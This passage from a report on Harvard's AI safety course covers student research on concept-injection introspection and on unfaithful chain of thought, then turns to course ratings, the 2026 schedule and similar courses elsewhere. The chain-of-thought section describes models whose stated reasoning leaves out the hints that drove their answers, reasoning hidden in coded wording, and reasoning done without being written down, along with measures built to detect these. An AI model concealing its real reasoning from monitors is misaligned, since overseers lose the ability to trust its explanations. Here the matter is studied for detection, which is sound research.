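Injection raised ΔL, the log odds of "yes" over "no", by about 3.2 both for the question about injected thoughts and for the unrelated questions. This multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 25. The general shift toward "yes" explained all of the model's apparent success at yes/no detection.

The researchers then used a test in which a preference for "yes" could not help. They showed the model ten sentences, injected a concept into one and asked which it was. The model was right in up to 88% of trials, against 10% for guessing. It also identified the stronger of two injections up to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On both tasks, accuracy fell to chance when the concept was injected into later layers of the model instead of early ones. Their explanation is that the model needs another 10 to 15 layers to turn the injection into an answer, while the injection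 fades from layer to layer.

It is doubtful that this counts as introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which an unusual prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four open models often still reported an injection, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two cases. They seemed to be responding to something odd rather than detecting interference with their internal states. Singh and colleagues did not run the ten-sentence test, but general sensitivity to oddness might explain success there too. The March preprint itself attributes the ability to ordinary mechanisms that the model also uses to process text.

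### Checking a chain of thought

Two projects examined whether a model's chain of thought accurately shows how it reached its answer. In one, Valerie Chen, MB Crosier Samuel and Nicolas Weninger put hints into questions and compared the model's stated reasoning with its behaviour. Simple wrong hints often influenced the answer without the reasoning showing it. The gap between reasoning and behaviour was smaller for hints that took several steps to work out. Correct hints could be as much of a problem as wrong ones, so a right answer doesn't guarantee that the stated reasoning shows how the model reached it.

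The other project became a preprint by Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*. It proposed three measures of whether a chain of thought is doing real work. Necessity compares the probability of the model's answer with its reasoning, p, with the probability of the same answer without it, q:

Necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

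Suppose the model gives its answer with probability 0.9 after reasoning and 0.1 without it. The natural logarithms are about −0.105 and −2.303, so Necessity is 2.197/2.408, or about 0.91. If the two probabilities are equal, the score is 0, which suggests the model did not need its reasoning.

The score can mislead when the model is already confident, so it makes sense to look at the probabilities too. A rise from 0.9 without reasoning to 0.99 with it gives a Necessity of 0.83, although the reasoning barely changed the outcome. A larger rise, from 0.1 to 0.5, gives only 0.54.

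The other two measures test whether the model still reaches its answer when someone rewords its reasoning or replaces it with reasoning about an unrelated problem. If rewording prevents this, the model may be relying on a code hidden in the original wording. If the model does just as well with the irrelevant text, it may be doing its actual reasoning without writing it down.

To test the measures, Liu and colleagues trained versions of a model to have each fault, using three kinds of puzzle. Each measure detected the fault it was meant to find, although the signal for coded reasoning sometimes weakened as training continued. The test of Necessity was rather easy. The version that made up reasons after the fact had the correct answer in its prompt, both with and without reasoning, so it had little need to reason. A model that settles on an answer early without being given it would be a harder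 test.

Only one of the eight co-authors, Manqing Liu, lists a Harvard affiliation. The others are at organisations such as Imperial College London and Geodesic Research, and all eight were already listed on the class project. The course may have given Liu a reason to finish a version of the work by December, but it is hard to credit it with the research as a whole.

### Late instructions and uneven feedback

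Students rated the assignments 4.19 out of 5 on average in Harvard's evaluation, against a department mean of 3.79, but they were less happy with how the staff organised them. Several students wanted more mini-projects. Some also wanted more time for the final project, for which they had only about a month, including Thanksgiving. One student already had another group project that term and had not expected this one, because it was not on the original syllabus.

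The staff did not always have grading rubrics ready when they set the assignments. One mini-project group was unsure how closely it had to match the published results, and had to ask near the deadline. One student complained that requirements or deadlines sometimes changed with less than a week to go, and blamed the reliance on one hard-working teaching fellow to devise the assignments. Instructions and submissions were spread across Slack, Google Forms and other websites. But another student called the expectations for the final project "reasonable and well communicated".

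Students rated the feedback on their work 3.59 on average, slightly below the department mean of 3.68. With 32 answers and a standard deviation of 1.32, the gap could easily be chance. Twelve students rated the feedback excellent, while nine rated it fair or unsatisfactory. One student wrote "Barely any feedback" and another found it "thorough and helpful". Some groups may have received much more feedback than others.

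Rinberg would start the final projects earlier and share the rubrics sooner. An earlier start would also give students time to comment on one or two other groups' proposals. He suggested giving extra credit for the weekly student experiments or letting them replace the mini-project. He would probably put the same effort into the list of project ideas again, since it may have helped even groups that chose their own topic. Rinberg spent a lot of time on the course and expects later versions to take less once the assignments and rubrics exist.

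## How the course was rated and how it is being repeated

Harvard sent its end-of-term evaluation to 65 students in CS 2881r, and 44 of them (68%) responded. They could skip questions, so most averages come from about 30 answers. The scale ran from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (excellent).

| Question | Answers | CS 2881r mean | Department mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course overall | 35 | 4.43 | 3.99 |
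| Course materials | 34 | 4.41 | 4.13 |
| Barak overall | 29 | 4.55 | 4.40 |
| Barak's lectures | 27 | 4.44 | 4.30 |
| Enthusiasm Barak generated | 28 | 4.75 | 4.51 |
| Barak's availability outside class | 24 | 4.04 | 4.27 |
| Barak's feedback on assignments | 16 | 3.94 | 4.37 |

Of the 35 students who rated the course overall, 23 called it excellent and one called it fair, the lowest rating it received. Twenty-two would recommend it "with enthusiasm", five were likely to recommend it, seven had reservations, and one was unlikely to recommend it.

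The overall rating is well above the department's, but 30 students did not give one. If those 30 had rated the course about 3.5 on average, halfway between good and very good, the class average would only have matched the department's. Students who skip an evaluation may well be less enthusiastic than those who fill it in, though this applies to the department's other courses too. The comparison also favours CS 2881r because its staff chose students partly for their interest in the subject. Fourteen students said the course met a degree requirement, but they too had applied for a place.

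Barak's lowest scores were for his time outside class. One student called his office hours "ad hoc and minimal", and another found them relaxed and recommended them to future students. Barak enjoyed them, and wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that hardly anyone comes to office hours in a typical course, but students in this one often came to discuss the future of AI.

The workload was light for a graduate course. Students reported an average of 5.47 hours a week outside class, with a median of 5. They rated its difficulty 2.78 out of 5, where 3 means moderate. Ten of the 32 who answered found it easy or very easy, and nobody found it very difficult. One student spent an hour or two most weeks, plus 10 to 15 hours in total on projects and experiments.

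### Too speculative or technical enough?

Students disagreed about how technical the course was. One listed "Very technical" among its strengths, and another called it "technical without being overbearing". But one student had expected to gain more technical skills from a technical elective, and felt that much of the course was speculation about how AI will change the future. Another said it had too little technical safety material for a "more serious understanding". A student who wrote "Fake, but in an interesting way" warned others not to expect to learn more machine learning.

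The students' varied backgrounds probably explain part of this disagreement. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, Rinberg estimated that about half the class were experienced undergraduates and the rest were graduate students, only some of them working towards a PhD. The class also included law students and engineers. One student thought this variety made the class worse because it was harder to form a well-matched project group.

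Several students asked for problem sets or more technical lectures. The low difficulty rating suggests that the course could have included them, at least for students with a background in computer science. A student from law might have found such problem sets much harder.

### Effects on students' plans

Harvard also asked students whether the course had affected their plans for study or work. Of the 32 students who responded, nine answered "very much so", nine "quite a bit", eight "moderately", five "somewhat" and one "not at all". The top two answers account for 56% of responses. If the course had little effect on the 33 students who did not respond, the share for the whole class would be 28%.

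The question covered any change of plans, so a student who had decided against AI safety could also have answered "very much so". The written comments mostly suggest greater interest in the field. One student now considered AI safety "the world's most important problem" and wanted to work on it soon. Another had focused on interpretability and now saw other ways to make AI safe. Others changed little. One took misalignment somewhat more seriously but still expected AI to be a "normal technology" in the near future, with harms such as job losses, scams and cyberattacks. Another liked the course but was not especially worried about AI and did not plan to change research interests entirely.

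Students rated the course highly as preparation for research. Of 30 students, 23 called it excellent for pointing to a possible dissertation topic or research lab, and 22 of 29 called it excellent for developing research skills. Harvard wrote these questions for graduate students, but others seem to have answered them too. Seventeen people rated how well the course prepared them for general examinations, which PhD students take, and Rinberg's estimates imply that the class had at most about 14 PhD students.

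Rinberg also ran his own survey, which 21 of 69 students answered. He had ChatGPT summarise the answers and edited the summary very little. According to the summary, the course increased interest in AI safety research, especially among students early in their academic careers. For some it confirmed an existing interest, and others did not plan to enter the field but felt better able to discuss it. The summary uses words such as "many" and "some" without counts, so readers cannot tell how common each view was. Rinberg found the answers very similar to those in Harvard's evaluation, but this is weak confirmation because many of the same students may have filled in both.

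Neither survey measured what students learned. The staff did not publish a test of knowledge from before and after the course, or a record of what students did afterwards. Students who passed a demanding entrance exercise over the summer might have gone into AI safety anyway. Because the staff scored this exercise, homework zero, they could compare students who narrowly got in with applicants who narrowly missed a place, and see how many in each group were working on AI safety a year or two later. The groups would be small, and the staff also considered interest and background in admissions, but this would be better evidence than asking students in December whether their plans had changed.

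### The autumn 2026 course

A student wrote in 2025 that the class was "pretty awesome" but might never run again. The course returned the following autumn, and Barak (2026) has posted student notes on six lectures.

| Date in 2026 | Topic | Speakers | Closest session in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably 3 Sept | Introduction | None listed | 4 Sept |
| 10 Sept | Cyber capabilities | Nicholas Carlini | 18 Sept |
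| 17 Sept | Modern training and use of language models | Boaz Barak | 11 Sept |
| 24 Sept | Recursive self-improvement and AI trajectories | Dwarkesh Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo | 9 Oct |
| 1 Oct | Economics of AI | Erik Brynjolfsson, Chad Jones | 30 Oct |
| 8 Oct | Grading, reward hacking and alignment | John Schulman | 23 Oct |

Patel interviews AI researchers on his podcast, and Kokotajlo led the work on the scenario *AI 2027*. Brynjolfsson and Jones are economists who study productivity and growth. Schulman co-founded OpenAI and developed widely used reinforcement learning methods.

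In 2026, Barak scheduled self-improvement and reward hacking about two weeks earlier than in 2025, and economics four weeks earlier. Model specifications and content policies, which took up the fourth and fifth weeks in 2025, are not among the first six topics in 2026. Carlini's 2025 session was about attacks on AI models, while the title of his 2026 lecture suggests more attention to models' ability to carry out attacks.

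Guests spoke at four of these six lectures, compared with two of the first six in 2025. This is understandable because students had liked the guests, but it does not address the complaint that Barak left too much to them. The choice of speakers may partly address the criticism that the course was too close to OpenAI. The only economist on the 2025 schedule worked at OpenAI, though there may have been another, since one student praised "the economists' presentations". In 2026, Barak invited two academic economists. Schulman and Kokotajlo both worked at OpenAI but left in 2024.

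Much less is public about how the 2026 course works. As of 23 November, Barak's blog listed no notes on lectures after 8 October, though this may be a delay in posting. The blog's listing gives no details of admission, assignments or grading, and no 2026 syllabus appears to be public, so it is unclear whether applicants still had to complete homework zero.

The same gap makes it hard to tell which of Rinberg's recommendations Barak followed. The notes on the economics lecture link to code for an experiment, so the student experiments have probably continued. There is no public information on whether students now get credit or more guidance for them, whether final projects started earlier, whether students saw the grading rubrics sooner, or whether the staff enforced the reading more strictly. Undergraduates still take the course, since several of the students who wrote the notes are in their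 second or third year.

### How other universities teach the subject

CS 2881r was new to Harvard, but other computer science departments had already taught AI safety. Stanford (2024) ran CS 120, a broad introduction, a year earlier. Peter Henderson taught Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025), a graduate seminar, in the spring before Barak's course. Barak gave a guest lecture there in March on how models can follow rules more reliably when they use more computation for reasoning, and Carlini spoke in April.

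UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) ran at the same time as CS 2881r. UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* (2026) followed in the spring, and Five Colleges' *Computer Science 690S* (2026) lists that course again for the autumn. In Germany, the University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) combined weekly lectures with exercises for master's students.

| Course | Regular work | Project | Closed-book test |
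|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard CS 2881r | Reading with online comments, optional experiments | Mini-project and final project | None |
| Princeton COS 598A | Two debates (35%), participation and reading responses (15%) | 50% | None |
| UC San Diego DSC 291 | Eight group homeworks (40%), reading log and attendance (10%) | 25% | Final quiz (25%) |
| UMass CS 690S | Reading critiques (20%), programming (20%) | 40% | Short quizzes in class (20%) |
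| Stanford CS 120 | Weekly quizzes with a week to finish, two peer reviews (10%) | One third | None |

The Princeton debates would have suited the Harvard students who wanted to challenge published work. Each week had two panels of 30 to 45 minutes. In each, one student presented a paper in at most eight minutes, two criticized it, two defended it, and then the whole class joined in. Critics who found the experiments unconvincing had to name the ones that were missing. The audience scored the paper before and after the debate, on a scale like the one conference reviewers use, and the teachers shared how the scores had changed. Princeton also gave students two months between the project proposal and the final paper, while the whole final project at Harvard took about a month.

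Barak encouraged students to use AI tools, and his course had no test that required them to work without AI. Scott Niekum's course at UMass Amherst also allows AI for nearly everything, but he gives frequent short quizzes in class. Students who did the assignments without relying too heavily on AI should not need to study for the quizzes. A few such quizzes would have given Barak's staff some of the evidence about learning that their surveys lack, although a quiz on basic knowledge cannot measure research ability.

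The UMass course is also more technical. It spends several classes on inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. Students need a strong background, ideally including graduate-level machine learning. They implement the methods in code, and before each class they submit a critique of the readings, usually two, with a strength, a weakness and an idea for further work. Niekum's schedule has one class on AI risks in general and none on economics or war.

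Some Harvard students wanted problem sets, and UC San Diego's course comes closer to that. Its students worked in groups of four on weekly homework, and in class they programmed an attack on an image classifier and tried to jailbreak a chatbot called TritonGPT. They could also earn a 5% bonus for a class presentation, similar to Rinberg's suggestion of extra credit for student experiments.

Stanford made its course easier to enter by letting students without a technical background write a literature review or policy recommendations for their project instead of running an experiment. The instructor also promised at least 14 days' notice of any change to the readings, whereas Barak sometimes gave a week or less. The longer notice gives students more time to read but rules out assigning papers published the same week as the class.

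CS 2881r put more weight than these courses on publishing students' work and on repeating published experiments, which was part of both the entrance exercise and the mini-project. It covered more of AI's effects on society than the UMass or San Diego courses, and Princeton's course came closest to it in breadth. Nobody has compared what students learn from the different formats.

### Reuse elsewhere

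There are few clear signs of the course's influence so far. The Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* (2026), "Mathematics for AI Safety", lists lecture notes from three similar courses: Barak's, Roger Grosse's at Toronto and Lionel Levine's at Cornell. This is evidence that other teachers know of Barak's course, but the Fields course, taught by Yevgeny Liokumovich in Toronto and online, is quite different. It covers the theory of deep learning, game theory, formal guarantees of safety and how weak evaluators can supervise stronger AI systems, a subject close to one Barak had declined to cover in theory. Students are graded only on their final project.

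A reader who commented on Barak's mid-term post had added the curriculum to AISafety.com's list of courses for self-study. Self-study may be the easiest way to reuse the material, since anyone can watch the lectures and attempt homework zero. It is not known how many people have done so.

The most direct offer to spread the course came from a grantmaker at "cG", who commented on Rinberg's post inviting faculty and graduate students at research universities to fill in a form if they wanted to run a version. The grantmaker said the organisation might help with administrative costs. "cG" is almost certainly Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy. Its staff use the abbreviation "CG" in a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Another employee writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that one of its teams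 tries to increase the number of talented people in the field, which fits the offer.

Rinberg wrote that he had already begun talking to people who wanted to start similar courses, but there is no public sign that any university has run one through this offer. The evaluation he linked to dates from the end of 2025, and a new course usually needs a teacher, a grant and a place in the timetable, so autumn 2026 was probably the earliest realistic start.

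Coefficient Giving has closed its grant programme for new university courses for the foreseeable future. Grants to mid-career academics were typically about $30,000 to $50,000 when they covered summer pay or time off from other teaching. The money could also pay for graduate assistants and up to $10,000 for guest speakers. The funder hoped recipients would teach their course at least three times and required them to submit student evaluations. Its list of past grants includes Daniel Brown's "Human-AI Alignment". The University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* has short homework assignments, a research project and discussions in which students take on different roles.

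Teachers may still have another way to apply for funding. In March 2026, UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) told the university's science faculty that Coefficient Giving was accepting proposals for projects that help new people start working on the risks of advanced AI. Grantmakers' time may be a tighter limit than money, since the recruitment post says very few people are available to find and assess projects.

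### What it takes to copy the course

Computing is affordable for a well-funded department. The full allowance for about 23 final projects was $11,500. If there were also about 23 mini-project groups, they would add $1,150. Reimbursing $40 to all 274 people who filled in the interest form would add another $10,960. The total of about $23,600 is an upper limit, and the real cost was probably far lower. Students also received OpenAI credits, which another teacher might have to buy or find a sponsor for. UC San Diego got free access to a fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines, an AI company, and said the sponsorship did not influence its course's content or grading.

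Staff time is harder to replace. Barak had four teaching fellows for about 70 students, and Rinberg still spent a great deal of time on the course. Another university can avoid some of this work because the staff have published the assignments, grading rubrics and project ideas. It would still need someone who knows the research well enough to advise about 20 groups on different topics. The materials will also go out of date quickly as new research appears. Barak had already changed the order and some of the topics by the second year.

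Most teachers could not match Barak's contacts, but Rinberg thinks less famous speakers could work too, and courses at other universities offer some support for this. Most of the named guests in Stanford's course were Stanford researchers, and the UMass schedule lists no guests. But a version without Harvard's popular guests might get lower ratings even if students learned just as much.

A teacher without such contacts could also assign Barak's recorded lectures and spend class time on debate or experiments. Students could not question the speakers, but they would have more time to examine their claims. The recordings have gaps because Harvard used a fixed camera that could miss the whiteboard and class discussion.
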